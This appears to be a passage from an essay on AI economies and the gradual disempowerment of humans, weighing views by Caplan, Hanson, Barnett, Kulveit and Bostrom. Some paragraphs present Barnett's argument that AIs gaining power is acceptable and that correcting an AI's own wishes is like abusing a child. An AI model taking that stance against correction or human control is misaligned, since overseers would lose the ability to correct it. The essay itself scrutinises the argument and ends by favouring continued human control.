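| Where do most machines live? | Increasingly in space | In a few dense cities |
| What protects humans? | Their votes, and laws built into the machines | Laws that the machines also rely on |

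In both accounts, humans avoid Korinek's race for land mainly because the machines live somewhere else. That separation is more believable if the machines are in space than if they are in cities on Earth. If energy use doubled every month along with the economy, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth in just over a year, and the waste heat would make the planet unliveable well before that.

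The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that the arrangement would stay peaceful. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he points out that ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. Ems typically run a thousand times faster than people, so they would live through about 33 generations of 30 years in one ordinary year. If each generation brought a 1% chance of war with humans, the chance of war within that year would be 28%. A small risk per em generation could therefore be a large one over a human retirement, though long experience of peace might also make each generation less likely to start a war.

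Caplan also disputes how well the ems themselves would live. In a review for Econlib (2016), he quotes Hanson's reminder that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that no parent would be comforted to hear this about their own child. Hanson answers that poor ems needn't suffer hunger, pain or sickness. But if ems have feelings, a small, idle minority would live in luxury while trillions of human-like minds worked for their upkeep.

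### Would it be a loss?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks human disempowerment need not be bad if it is peaceful. He points out that many European aristocrats lived well after their class had lost its dominance. His main argument is moral, though. Parents let their children grow up, gain power and shape the future, and he sees no good reason to refuse a sophisticated AI the same freedom just because it isn't biological.

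Moravec had few qualms about keeping brilliant machines in permanent service, because designers could make them enjoy it. Barnett objects by comparing this to a proposal to engineer children who exist only to serve their parents and are forcibly corrected if they develop wishes of their own. Most people would be horrified, and making the children enjoy their role would hardly make the proposal more acceptable.

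The comparison with children works best for ems, who would remember having been human. It is weaker for an AI developed from warehouse software, because parents can expect their children to share many of their values, and people have less reason to expect that of such an AI. One reader asked Barnett whether he was surrendering in advance to whoever took over and, if so, whether the reader could have all his possessions. The question is a little unfair, since Barnett wants AIs to gain power lawfully, but his argument leaves out that people can reasonably care who inherits the future as well as how they inherit it.

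Kulveit and colleagues think that losing control would be an enormous loss even if people lived comfortably, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. Wealth would make up for only part of this. People with 1% of a vast economy could buy excellent health care, build cathedrals and travel around the solar system. But they couldn't stop whoever controlled the other 99% from dismantling Mercury, or decide that some technology should never exist, because those choices require control over what others do.

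Another worry is that a comfortable life would depend on the machines' goodwill. Some philosophers hold that people are dominated whenever someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if no one ever does. On that view, a pet with a kind owner is still in a bad position. Bales does not treat every loss of human control as bad, however, and notes that it matters whether those losing it are a democratic public or a cruel dictator.

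The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different fear in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Korinek notes that a machine can absorb resources without being conscious, so an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". If humans survived as a rich minority in such an economy, they would enjoy some of its output, but nearly all of it might benefit no one.

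Barnett expects advanced AIs to be conscious, because consciousness seems widespread among animals and so probably does something useful that AIs would need too. He may be right, but nobody knows how to check. An AI trained on human writing could describe a rich inner life whether or not it had one.

This uncertainty is a good reason not to hurry to give machines control. People who kept control could still hand it over later, once they understood machine minds better, but if they gave it away now, they probably couldn't get it back. Waiting would do little harm if machines feel nothing, but terrible harm if billions of them are already conscious and somebody owns them.
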